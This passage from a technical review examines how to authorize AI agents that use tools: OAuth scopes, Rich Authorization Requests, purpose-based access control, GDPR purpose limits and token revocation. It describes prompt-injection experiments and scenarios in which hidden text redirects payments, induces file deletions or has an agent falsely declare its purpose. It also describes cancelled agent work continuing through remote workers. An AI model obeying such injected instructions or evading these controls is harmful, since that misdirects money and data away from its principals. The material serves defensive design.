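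Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of finer-grained scopes. The experiment gave five small open models 128 hand-written tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with an injected instruction in the material they retrieved. The test replayed each call a model chose against a broad token and three scoped alternatives, always from an equivalent starting state. The models chose 2,054 out-of-scope calls, of which 1,649 took effect with the broad token and the rest failed for other reasons. None took effect with the scoped tokens, and the checks refused none of the 2,463 in-scope calls.

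Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced boundary should let no overreaching calls through. The broad token's result is more informative because it means about 80% of those calls would have had real consequences. The lack of wrongful refusals is less impressive, since the researcher wrote a suitable scope for every task in advance. A firm would have to write its own scopes, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging least-privilege systems by their false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

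### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

The 2012 OAuth 2.0 standard defines a scope, in the wording of the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021), as a "space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings". For example, an agent might ask for "payments accounts.read". Each authorization server defines what its strings mean, and a string usually stands for a kind of operation or a whole service.

Open Banking, which publishes the UK's standards for outside access to bank accounts, has payment providers use a single scope, "payments". Its *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* explains that OAuth has no standard way to specify a scope that fixes an amount and a date. The bank therefore keeps the details in a separate consent record.

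*Rich Authorization Requests*, or RAR, puts those details into OAuth itself. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a parameter called "authorization_details", which holds a structured description of what the caller wants to do. Adapted from their own example, a request for the invoice payment would look like this:

```
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
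    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["bank-payments"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00" },
    "creditorName": "Supplier S",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4471"
  }
]
```

The "type" field determines which other fields may appear, and the authorization server must refuse a request with a type or field it does not recognise. In the usual OAuth flow, the server then shows the details to a person and asks for consent. An agent acting under its own identity can use a flow in which the server checks the request against the firm's policy for that agent and does not need to ask anyone. Once the request is approved, the server issues a token and makes the approved details available to the bank, either inside the token or when the bank looks the token up. The bank checks the actual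 transfer against those details. Nothing in this object limits the agent to one transfer, so the bank must also count the transfers.

In RAR, listing several actions and several types of data in one object requests every combination of them, so a request can cover more than its writer intended. Suppose the accounts agent needs to read invoices and write payment notes. If it puts "read", "write", "invoices" and "notes" in one object, it also gets permission to rewrite invoices, including the amounts it is supposed to pay. To avoid this, it has to send two objects, one for reading invoices and one for writing notes.

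A harder problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Attenuation requires a server to tell whether the new grant is narrower than the old one. RAR has no standard procedure for this because each service gives the fields its own meaning. For example, "write" may include "read" in some services but not others. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore leave the comparison to the definition of each type. The standard also lacks a machine-readable description of the types, as Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. As a result, an agent connecting to a new bank cannot discover the required fields unless someone has arranged them beforehand. Zehavi has drafted an extension that would add such a description.

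### Roles, attributes and relationships

The RAR request names one supplier. A firm with 300 suppliers also needs general rules for which requests to approve. It can base these rules on the agent's role, the attributes of the things involved, or the relationships between those things.

| Basis | Rule for the accounts agent | What the decision point looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Anyone with the role "payables clerk" may transfer from the payment account | The agent's role |
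| Attributes | A finance agent may transfer up to €5,000 if the payee's status is "existing supplier" | Facts about the agent, the payee and the call |
| Relationships | An agent may pay an invoice if it is assigned to the task for that invoice, and only to the supplier that issued it | Links between agent, task, invoice and supplier |

Suppose text hidden in the PDF of invoice 4471 changes the payee to an account the firm has never used. The role rule allows the payment, but the attribute and relationship rules block it. If the text instead names T, the attribute rule also allows the payment, because T is an existing supplier. Only the relationship rule blocks it, because T did not issue invoice 4471. None of the three rules, as written here, would stop the agent from paying S €1,940 instead of €1,840. To prevent that, the firm would need to add a check that compares the payment with the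 amount on the invoice.

Roles remain popular because an auditor can read a short list and see who can do what. But they were designed for people who hold a job for years, while an agent may need a permission for ten minutes. Attributes adapt better because a single rule also covers suppliers the firm adds later. However, an error in the supplier file immediately produces a wrong permission.

Authorization based on relationships needs the most upkeep. OpenFGA, a system for storing and checking relationships, has published a guide for agents in which an agent starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the software writes relationships that let the task use particular tools on particular resources, for example to create tickets only in project X. Each check can require both that the task has the permission and that the calling agent is assigned to the task, so other agents cannot use the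 task's permissions. When the task ends, the software deletes the relationships.

This makes the third grain possible if something writes the right links for every task. The same guide shows how to store an "always allow this" answer, which gives the agent that permission in all its sessions. Storing that answer brings back the standing permissions that tired users tend to grant.

### Whether finer scopes can be enough

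Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that refining scopes can never close the gap between what an agent may do and what its user asked for. Part of their argument is that it would take too many scopes. A bank with a separate scope for every payment to one of 300 suppliers, in whole cents up to €10,000, would need 300 million scopes, and more if it added dates and references. Amounts are also effectively continuous, so grouping them into bands would reduce the number of scopes but permit wrong amounts. A band from €1,500 to €2,000 would cover invoice 4471 but let the agent overpay by up to €160.

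Their other point is that some values aren't known when the grant is written. They give the example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase has to check the amount, but the amount depends on a balance held at Citi, which may change before the agent makes the payment.

Sharma and colleagues accept that RAR can state an exact amount and payee, but object that each call then needs its own request, which leads back to asking the user at every step. They also reject spending caps as a substitute, because if a user says "pay $100", a $500 limit does not mean the agent may pay $499. They reserve the word "authorization" for permission to carry out one particular task, and call a general cap "access control". In their tests, they kept the tool the same and changed the amount or the recipient. A check that looked only at the tool necessarily passed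 every altered call.

The arguments from combinations and amounts are strong against a fixed menu of scopes but much weaker against a rule with variables. The rule "the payee issued the invoice, and the amount equals the amount due" covers all 300 million combinations in one line and is exact to the cent. The objection about RAR is also weaker when each request is checked against a policy instead of reviewed by a person.

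Values known only at run time are a more serious difficulty, depending on who holds them. The firm's decision point can look up the amount of invoice 4471 because the firm owns the ledger. Chase can't look up a Citi balance, and it can't rely on the agent to report it truthfully. Sharma and colleagues propose that servers sign the values they return and work out the permitted calls from the user's request.

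For many routine tasks, it is enough to set a range and name the recipient. UK banks already accept variable recurring payments on this basis. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026) defines them as a series of payments under one long-held consent, which the customer authenticates when setting it up. The amounts can vary within agreed limits. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* mention a maximum for each payment and a limit for each period. *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, from Plaid, which sells the service, describes payments to a single payee that don't require a new bank login each time.

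The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, applies a similar idea to shopping agents. When the user is absent, the agent works under constraints the user approved earlier. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a vendor's summary, these can include an amount range, allowed payees and a range of dates. The agent then fills in one exact purchase, so the user can write a fairly broad grant while the verifier always receives a fully specified payment.

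If the grant lets the accounts agent pay S up to €2,000, a single payment can exceed invoice 4471 by at most €160, and the firm knows S and can ask for a refund. If the grant allowed any payee, the whole €2,000 could go to a stranger. Naming the payee therefore protects the firm more than lowering the limit, at least while S is honest. It works poorly for tasks that require new payees, such as booking hotels in unfamiliar cities.

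### A draft for authorizing agent operations

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, propose a way to get a person's consent to a bounded rule and then enforce it on later calls. Their example is a shopping agent:

1. The user asks the agent to "add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night".
2. The agent turns this into a policy rule, `allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }`, and sends it to the authorization server in a signed request.
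3. The user sees a plain statement of the plan, which is to add items under $50 to the cart during the promotion, until 23:59, and confirms it.
4. The server issues a token that points to the rule and includes a signed record of what the user saw and when they agreed.
5. When the agent makes a call, the shop's server checks it against the rule and executes or denies it.

The record would help in a dispute because it shows that the software interpreted "cheap" as under $50 and that the user accepted that interpretation. Version 01 of the draft, also by Liu and colleagues, lists this among the purposes of its audit trail.

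But in the example, the sentence the user approves differs from the rule the shop enforces. The sentence mentions adding items to a cart, but the rule tests only the amount, so on its own it would also allow a $49 purchase. The example is simplified, and a real rule could also test the kind of operation. However, the agent writes the rule, and a hijacked agent might write one that is too broad. The protection therefore depends on the authorization server describing the rule accurately to the user.

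The draft is a proposal, not a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, which has not endorsed this one. Version 02, from March 2026, was due to expire on 17 September 2026 and, by its own terms, should be cited only as "work in progress". RFC 9396, by contrast, has been through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues submitted in July 2026, is another draft that combines several OAuth extensions. It is intended as information for implementers, not as a standard.

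### Requests that stay inside the scope

Even a well-written scope leaves a question about the operations it permits. Leong (2026) tested this with file deletions in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The experiment comes from the paper's October 2026 revision, which corrects Leong's interpretation of the first version's headline results and withdraws some earlier claims.

In Leong's experiment, the software running the agent held a token to delete files in one temporary folder and never showed it to the model. The model then received a validly signed record whose text asked for a deletion, as if a trusted program had passed on an attacker's message. Leong used sixteen such messages with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model could make up to three calls and could retry after a refusal. A gate outside the model checked the path in each deletion call, and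 permitted calls deleted real files in a sandbox. Leong checked the results by comparing the files before and after.

| Target of the requested deletion | Trials | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the folder | 36 | 31 | None executed |
| Outside, through a path that climbs out of the folder | 36 | 21 | None executed |
| Outside, through a link placed inside the folder | 36 | 34 | None executed |
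| Inside the folder | 42 | 41 | Deletion in 31 trials |

The gate stopped all 31 attempts to delete a target outside the folder, 28 because they were out of scope and three because they gave no path. When the target was inside the folder, the induced deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials (74%). Legitimate deletions that the owner had approved went through in 120 of 150 trials (80%), so the attacker's requests succeeded almost as often as the owner's. A limit on output length had cut off some of Claude's calls. With a larger limit, 36 of 42 induced deletions and 144 of 150 legitimate ones went through.

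All 34 attempts in the trials with links used a path that looked as if it was inside the permitted folder. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed every one. Leong's gate followed the link and checked the real location. Payments need the same care, because a grant to pay "supplier S" is only as safe as the lookup that turns that name into an account number.

Leong describes this as a test of whether the checks work as written, and does not claim that they would withstand a determined attacker. A correct check should produce the zeros. The 74% comes from three models and includes only the messages, out of sixteen, that named a target inside the folder. Leong worked alone and has released no code or data with the paper. The finding about in-scope deletions doesn't depend much on the exact percentage, though, because it follows from how a scope check works.

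A scope check is a function of the caller, the operation and the grant $G$:

$$\text{decision} = f(\text{identity}, k, r, x, G)$$

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay S €1,840, and a week later an injected instruction leads the agent to request the same transfer. Both calls have the same caller, payee and amount, so if the grant is still in force, the function must return the same answer. Its inputs don't include who or what prompted the agent. The agent cannot reliably supply that information, because it may believe that the injected instruction came from its principal.

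Narrower permissions reduce the number of cases in which a request induced by an attacker matches one the user wants. An attacker can make an agent with access to a whole folder delete any file in it, but if the agent may delete only one named file, the attacker can cause only a deletion that somebody had already authorized. That does little harm unless the deletion comes too early, because a file can be deleted only once. A payment, however, can be made twice. In a pilot, Hagverdiyev saw a scoped token let an agent repeat a legitimate payment, because the grant matched both payments. To refuse the second, the decision point would have needed information that the bill had already been paid, which was in neither the call nor the grant.

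## Purpose: what the access is for

Suppose the firm also sells goods to the public, and one agent handles both its deliveries and its advertising. On Monday the agent reads customer 208's address to print a parcel label. On Tuesday it reads the address again to post the customer a catalogue. The firm has promised to use customers' addresses only for deliveries, so it should permit the first read and deny the second.

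Identity, scope and time cannot separate the two calls. The same agent asks the same database for the same field, with a token that covers reading addresses. A shorter-lived token wouldn't help, because the agent could look up the address for the catalogue a minute after looking it up for the label. As with the repeated payment to supplier S, identical inputs produce identical answers. The decision function therefore needs another input, the purpose $p$:

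$$\text{decision} = f(\text{identity}, k, r, x, p, G)$$

The firm could instead run two agents and let only the delivery agent read addresses. That works well when the jobs separate cleanly, because the decision point can check which agent is asking instead of what the address is for. It works less well when one agent needs the same address for deliveries, returns and complaints. It also doesn't limit what the delivery agent does with an address after reading it. If the firm keeps a single agent, it needs a value of $p$ that the decision point can rely on.

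### Purposes on data and on requests

In purpose-based access control, both the data and the request carry a purpose, and the decision point compares them. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific. This is a shortened version of their example:

```
General purpose
  Administration
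  Purchase
  Shipping
  Marketing
    Direct marketing
      by email
      by phone
      by post
    Third-party marketing
```

Each item of data has a set $A$ of allowed purposes and a set $D$ of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it as well, because a request for "marketing" in general could include the kind of marketing that the firm has prohibited. If the two sets conflict, the prohibition wins:

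$$\text{permit} \iff p \in A^{\downarrow} \ \land\ p \notin D^{\updownarrow}$$

Here $A^{\downarrow}$ contains the allowed purposes and their descendants, and $D^{\updownarrow}$ contains the prohibited purposes with their descendants and ancestors. Suppose the firm labels customer 208's address with "general purpose" as allowed and "direct marketing" as prohibited:

| Purpose of the request | In $A^{\downarrow}$? | In $D^{\updownarrow}$? | Decision |
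|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Yes | No | Permit |
| Direct marketing by post | Yes | Yes, below the prohibited purpose | Deny |
| Marketing | Yes | Yes, above the prohibited purpose | Deny |
| Third-party marketing | Yes | No | Permit |

The rule lets the agent read the address to ship the parcel but not to send the firm's catalogue. However, the last row shows a mistake in the label, which still lets the agent read the address for another company's advertising. The firm could prohibit all marketing, or deny every purpose by default and allow only purchase and shipping. An explicit prohibition is still useful when several people edit the labels, because it overrides anything a colleague later allows.

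The matching rule takes the request's purpose as given. Byun and colleagues have users state their purpose, and the system checks whether the user's role may claim it. Conditions can narrow this permission. For example, a firm can let only the email marketing staff who send service updates claim "service updates" as a purpose, and can restrict the claim to business hours. These conditions do little to constrain an agent that handles both deliveries and advertising, because its role lets it claim either purpose, so it can claim "shipping" and then use the address to send the catalogue.

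### Purpose as part of a plan

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) also object that people can act outside the purposes of their role. They point out that earlier methods assumed somebody already knew which actions served which purpose. They define an action as being for a purpose when it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

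If the courier loses customer 208's parcel, the agent still read the address in order to deliver it. A definition that counted an action as being for a purpose only if it furthered that purpose would get this case wrong. Tschantz and colleagues tested whether people judge purpose by plans or by results. They asked 187 people about a hospital rule that staff may share a patient's record with a specialist only for treatment. When a case worker shared the record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The questions described each plan explicitly, which may have led people to think about plans more than they otherwise would.

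To make the definition precise, Tschantz and colleagues describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process, a set of states with the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. A reward $r_p(s, a)$ measures how well action $a$ in state $s$ serves purpose $p$. A plan $\sigma$ chooses an action for every state, and the best plans maximize the expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r_p(s_i, \sigma(s_i))\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

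The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The definition also excludes plans with redundant steps, since otherwise a plan could include pointless actions after achieving its goal. An action in a given state can be for purpose $p$ only if one of the remaining plans includes it in that state.

Their example is a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and may send it to his own private practice for a special test. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases the test finds one with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the choices have these values:

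| X-ray | Without sending it | Sending it first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | $12$ | $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$ |
| Unclear | $0$ | $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 12 = 8.64$ |

A doctor planning only for treatment would send the unclear X-rays and keep the clear ones. If the log shows that he sent a clear one, the auditor can rule out treatment as his sole purpose. This conclusion depends on the auditor's model being accurate. If second opinions improved the diagnosis even for clear X-rays, sending one might be part of a treatment plan.

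If the doctor sent an unclear X-ray, the auditor cannot establish why, because the doctor did what someone planning for treatment would do but also earned money from the referral. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that somebody acted only for a permitted purpose, although this doctor at least behaved as if he were obeying the rule. Under a rule against acting for profit, however, an auditor can prove compliance if no profit-seeking plan fits the log. If one does fit, the auditor cannot tell whether the doctor acted for profit.

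The paper goes too far in claiming that the doctor's whole treatment strategy would also be optimal for profit. It gives each referral a profit of 9, so a doctor who wanted only profit would also refer patients with clear X-rays. A long record could therefore expose a doctor who refers everybody, when treatment requires referring about one patient in ten, but not a doctor who profits only from justified referrals.

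Checking plans this way is also slow. On a small laptop, the paper's program took between 1.3 and 27 seconds per check for a model with 1,088 states, and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250. That is too slow to run on every call an agent makes, but a firm can run the analysis in advance and turn the result into a simple rule. The paper does this for a regional store of medical records in which a doctor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a typical patient. Reading that patient's record would count as treatment only if it helped the patient about 9,700 times as much as general study would have. A hospital could therefore forbid doctors to read a patient's record unless they have a reason to expect to see that patient. The equivalent rule for customer 208 would let the agent read the address only while an order is waiting to be shipped.

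### Declared, assigned and inferred purposes

A decision point can get the purpose of a call from the agent, from a workflow the agent is part of, or from somebody who examines the agent's behaviour. A customer's message might contain hidden text telling the agent to collect addresses for an advertiser.

If the agent declares its own purpose, the attack succeeds easily. The attacker can use the hidden text to tell the agent to declare "shipping", and that declaration looks the same as a true one.

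The declaration can still limit how a token is used. When the agent declares "shipping", the authorization server can write that purpose into the token, and the catalogue service can refuse the token. This stops a thief, another agent or the same agent on a later task from reusing a delivery token for advertising. It also gives an auditor a specific claim to check. The Hippocratic databases of Agrawal and colleagues, which Tschantz and colleagues review, compare each request with earlier requests for the same stated purpose and flag unusual ones. An attacker whose requests resemble ordinary deliveries would pass that comparison.

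A workflow can assign the purpose instead, as Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard proposed for access control in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (2009). When customer 208 places an order, the order system opens a delivery task and marks the calls within it as "shipping, customer 208". The manipulated agent cannot change that mark, so the decision point refuses its request for customer 209's address. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a check that the purpose can still be achieved. If customer 208 has cancelled the order, the agent no longer needs the address, even though shipping is still an allowed purpose.

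This protection works only if the agent cannot open its own tasks. If it can create a fake order for customer 209, it can also obtain a delivery task and the address. Somebody also has to decide which workflows serve which purposes. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Jafari and colleagues leave this decision to intuition. Fixed workflows also remove some of the freedom that makes agents useful. If an agent finds a sensible but unforeseen way to deliver a parcel, the system will refuse it until somebody adds that method to the workflow.

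An auditor can infer the purpose from the agent's behaviour without relying on the agent to be honest. If the agent reads 5,000 addresses while twelve parcels are waiting, no reasonable delivery plan explains the log. But the auditor finds this out only after the agent has read the addresses. If the agent reads only the twelve addresses it needs and then sends them to the advertiser, the reads look innocent, and the auditor will catch this only if the log includes outgoing messages.

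Agents also create a problem for inference that the doctor didn't. A language model may read the same record three times or take a detour that a perfect planner would avoid, and the planning test treats each redundant step as a violation. An auditor who applied the test strictly would get many false alarms, but tolerating some redundancy would make it easier for an attacker to hide misuse. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that automates part of the audit by checking conditions such as timing, but somebody must still check purposes by other means.

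The safest arrangement for the delivery agent is one where the order system assigns the purpose before the call and an auditor compares the agent's reads with the shipments afterwards.

### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

In the European Union, purpose is also a legal limit. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The article covers customer 208's address, and supplier S's details if S is a sole trader. The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, so the firm is still responsible if its agent chose to read the address.

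A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. Article 6(4) sets out how to judge this when neither the person's consent nor a specific law covers the new purpose. The firm must consider, among other things:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether it is sensitive;
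- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption.

The address is not especially sensitive and using it to send a catalogue has mild consequences, but the firm promised to use it only for deliveries, so the customer has good reason not to expect advertising. The case for passing the address to another company is weaker still. A person at the firm has to weigh these factors, because a decision point can't do so by looking up a position in a tree. The person records the result in the data's label, which the decision point can then apply to every call. Customers also have a separate right to object to direct marketing.

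#### Proposed amendments

Neither article had changed by late November 2026, although amendments were under way. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November, still describes the negotiations as upcoming.

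The proposed change to Article 5(1)(b) concerns archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. The current text already treats further processing for these purposes as not incompatible with the original purpose. Under the Commission's version, reproduced by Compliance & Risks, such processing would be compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), also drops the separate compatibility test but requires appropriate safeguards and respect for purpose limitation. The change wouldn't help the firm send catalogues, but it could matter if the firm let an agent study customers' orders and called the work research. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the accompanying definition of scientific research could cover commercial AI development.

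The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a broader objection from the campaign group noyb. Under a new Article 88bis in the member states' text, companies that use or train AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data. Critics argue that this would justify processing because it involves AI, whatever the purpose. But legitimate interest is only a legal basis for processing, and the GDPR also requires purpose limitation under Article 5(1)(b). As reported, the new article doesn't repeal that rule, so a firm would still need a specified purpose. How much this would restrict AI processing in practice could depend on the courts.

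#### What authorities have said about agents

Four data protection authorities published documents on agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*: the European Data Protection Supervisor, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Spain's AEPD and Türkiye's KVKK. The KVKK lists purpose limitation among the main risks. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's January report is not formal guidance. In the passages that NAVEX quotes, the ICO expects organisations to have a clear purpose for the information an agent uses and to specify a purpose for each stage of development.

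That is difficult when one agent does several jobs. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) focuses on the agent's memory, where information from different jobs can mix. The options range from a single store, from which the agent chooses what to use, to a memory that the firm divides by activity, case and user. The AEPD wants firms to separate at least the activities, so that an agent cannot take a password somebody gave it for one purpose and use it to log in for another. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* calls the danger "purpose drift", and adds that keeping data "just in case" can itself conflict with purpose limitation.

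Activity logs create a similar problem. A firm needs them to investigate errors and attacks, but the AEPD warns that a language model serving several activities may collect prompts and conclusions about the same people from all of them. Somebody may then reuse the logs for another purpose, such as adjusting the model. Osborne Clarke explains in its summary of the Spanish guidance that a firm will struggle to show that it respected the purpose if it can't reconstruct where data went. The firm therefore has to keep the logs and give them their own purpose and access rules.

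### Use after access

If an agent remembers data, a check at the database can't stop it from reusing that data for another purpose. The agent may read customer 208's address on Monday for a genuine delivery, remember it, and use it for the catalogue on Tuesday. It doesn't query the database again, so the decision point can't refuse the second use. One could object that purpose doesn't belong in an authorization decision at all, because it concerns what happens to data after the decision point has released it.

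This objection is much weaker for payments, because the call that the gateway checks is itself the use. The firm can usually check a fact, such as whether the ledger contains an unpaid invoice for that amount, instead of asking what the payment is for. If a forged reminder asks the agent to pay supplier S for goods that never arrived, the gateway can also look for a purchase order and a delivery record, which the agent isn't allowed to create. If either is missing, the payment fails the purpose test, whatever the agent believed.

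For data, the usual response is *usage control*, which keeps applying conditions after access is granted. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's *The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model* (2004) describes a model in which a system can check conditions during use, stop the use if they no longer hold, and impose obligations. The firm could release the address to a label-printing program on condition that the program deletes it when the parcel leaves. But this works only if the firm controls the program, since an ordinary agent that has received the address as text can ignore the condition.

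Another approach is to track the purpose of data through the software. Hayati and Abadi, whose method Tschantz and colleagues describe, label each input with the purposes it may serve and each piece of code with the purpose it works for. If an address labelled "shipping" could flow into code labelled "marketing", the program fails to compile. The method suits conventional software, in which a programmer can separate the shipping code from the marketing code. A language model uses the same weights for both, so labelling the model would not help the compiler separate the two purposes.

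For an agent, the strictest-label approach to confidential data carries over to purposes. An output may serve only the purposes that every item the agent has read allows:

$$A_{\text{output}} = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Suppose the address may be used only for shipping, and the order history for shipping and analysis. An output based on both may be used only for shipping, so the shipping-label printer accepts it and the catalogue service refuses it. This restriction holds even if hidden text causes the agent to rephrase or encode the address, because the output's purpose label depends on what the agent has read, not on how the output is worded. It also holds when the address comes from memory, provided the software stores the purpose label with it.

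The rule is restrictive because the software cannot determine which items influenced an output. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their planning account to the use of information, but applying it to an agent would require a model of the agent's planning. Without one, the software has to treat everything the agent has read as an influence on the output. Once the agent has read customer 208's address, it can't send a catalogue to anyone in the same run, even to customers who asked for one. If it reads a delivery address and then a mailing list that allows only marketing, the two have no permitted purpose in common, so it can't send anything.

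The firm can avoid most of this by starting a fresh run, with separate memory, for each purpose. This is close to the division the AEPD recommends and to the two-agent arrangement the firm might have chosen at the outset. The labels still have no effect once data moves to software that doesn't enforce them. For example, the courier receives customer 208's address printed on a parcel, and from then on the firm depends on its contract with the courier and on the law.

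## Time: expiry, withdrawal and changes before execution

A grant can be right about identity, audience, scope and purpose and still be out of date when the agent uses it. Suppose the finance manager approves the payment of invoice 4471 on Tuesday morning, and the agent queues it for Thursday. On Thursday the decision point has four separate things to establish:

| Question | Condition for invoice 4471 | What can go wrong |
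|---|---|---|
| When does the grant start and end? | It runs from Tuesday 09:00 to Friday 17:00 | The agent retries a failed payment the following Monday |
| How often may the agent use it? | Once | The bank's confirmation gets lost and the agent pays again |
| Has anyone withdrawn it? | The finance manager has not cancelled her approval | She cancels on Wednesday, but the bank doesn't hear of it |
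| Do the facts behind it still hold? | The amount due and S's account are the same as on Tuesday | On Wednesday S issues a credit note for €300 |

At time $t$ the grant is in force only if all four conditions hold:

$$\text{in force}(t) = (t_0 \le t < t_1) \land (u < n) \land \lnot w(t) \land f(t)$$

The grant starts at $t_0$ and ends at $t_1$, $u$ is the number of uses so far, and $n$ is the number allowed. The term $w(t)$ is true if somebody has withdrawn the grant, and $f(t)$ is true if the facts still hold. Expiry is the easiest to check, because the bank needs only a clock. The other three depend on records that change, often in somebody else's system. A later start date can leave people time to object before the money moves.

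### Short-lived tokens and revocation

Suppose a token lives for $T$ minutes, and the bank checks only its signature and expiry time. If the finance manager withdraws the agent's authority when the token is $a$ minutes old, the agent can keep using it for another $T - a$ minutes. The longest possible delay is $T$. If the withdrawal falls at a random moment in the token's life, the average delay is

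$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-a)\,da = \frac{T}{2}$$

With one-hour tokens, a withdrawal takes up to an hour to take effect, and half an hour on average. Five-minute tokens cut the maximum to five minutes and the average to two and a half, provided the authorization server refuses to renew them after the withdrawal. But an agent that works ten hours a day then needs 120 tokens instead of ten, and a ten-minute server outage stops every agent.

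Longer-lived tokens need some form of cancellation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how programs send a cancellation request to the authorization server. How soon the bank stops accepting a cancelled token depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are references that the bank looks up at the server on every call. A cancelled reference fails at its next use, but the bank can't check references while the server is down. A self-contained token includes its own signed details, so the bank can accept it without contacting the server, and will keep accepting it after cancellation unless the server notifies the bank some other way.

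One way to withdraw a token before it expires is a revocation list, which the server publishes and the bank fetches every few minutes. If the fetches succeed, the delay before the bank sees a withdrawal is at most the time between fetches. Lists work well with expiry because the server can drop a token from the list once it has expired.

Some Microsoft services subscribe to critical events, such as a user's termination or a password reset, under a scheme called continuous access evaluation. Before this, access to the company's Azure DevOps service could continue for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account (Wong, 2025). Tokens in these sessions also last longer, up to 28 hours instead of the normal 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026).

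Events usually arrive quickly, although Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory* mentions delays of up to 15 minutes. Withdrawal therefore usually takes effect sooner than with ordinary tokens, but if an event never reaches a service, the token may keep working there for more than a day. This matters for agents because the scheme now extends to programs' own identities. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a 26 August post on revoking these identities' tokens instantly.

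Expiry times and revocation lists don't track the progress of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term *authorization decay* for authority that becomes stale or excessive as work proceeds. If the agent pays invoice 4471 on Tuesday, its authority to pay that invoice should end then, even though the token is valid until Friday. A token can also expire halfway through a job, and asking a person to renew it each time adds to approval fatigue.

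### What a withdrawal can still stop

By the time the finance manager changes her mind, the payment may have left the agent:

| Where the payment is | What she has to do to stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent is still preparing it | Revoke the agent's token |
| A payments agent has it, with a token of its own | Revoke that token as well |
| It is waiting in the gateway's queue | Have the gateway check again before sending it |
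| The bank has accepted it for Friday | Get the bank to cancel it |
| The bank has executed it | Ask S for a refund |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an apparently complete shutdown can fail. An agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes the original token and sees the agent's process end. But a remote worker picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase. Cancelling a task through MCP or A2A doesn't prevent this, because both protocols treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that all the underlying work stops. Shutting down the worker would be too drastic, since it may also be working for another manager whose authority is still valid.

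Their remedy first retires the authority at its source, so that nobody can derive new tokens from it. Each service that could still complete an action then installs a *fence*, a rule that refuses anything that relies on the retired authority. The services also account for messages in transit. If a service can't confirm that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and the controller must not treat it as success.

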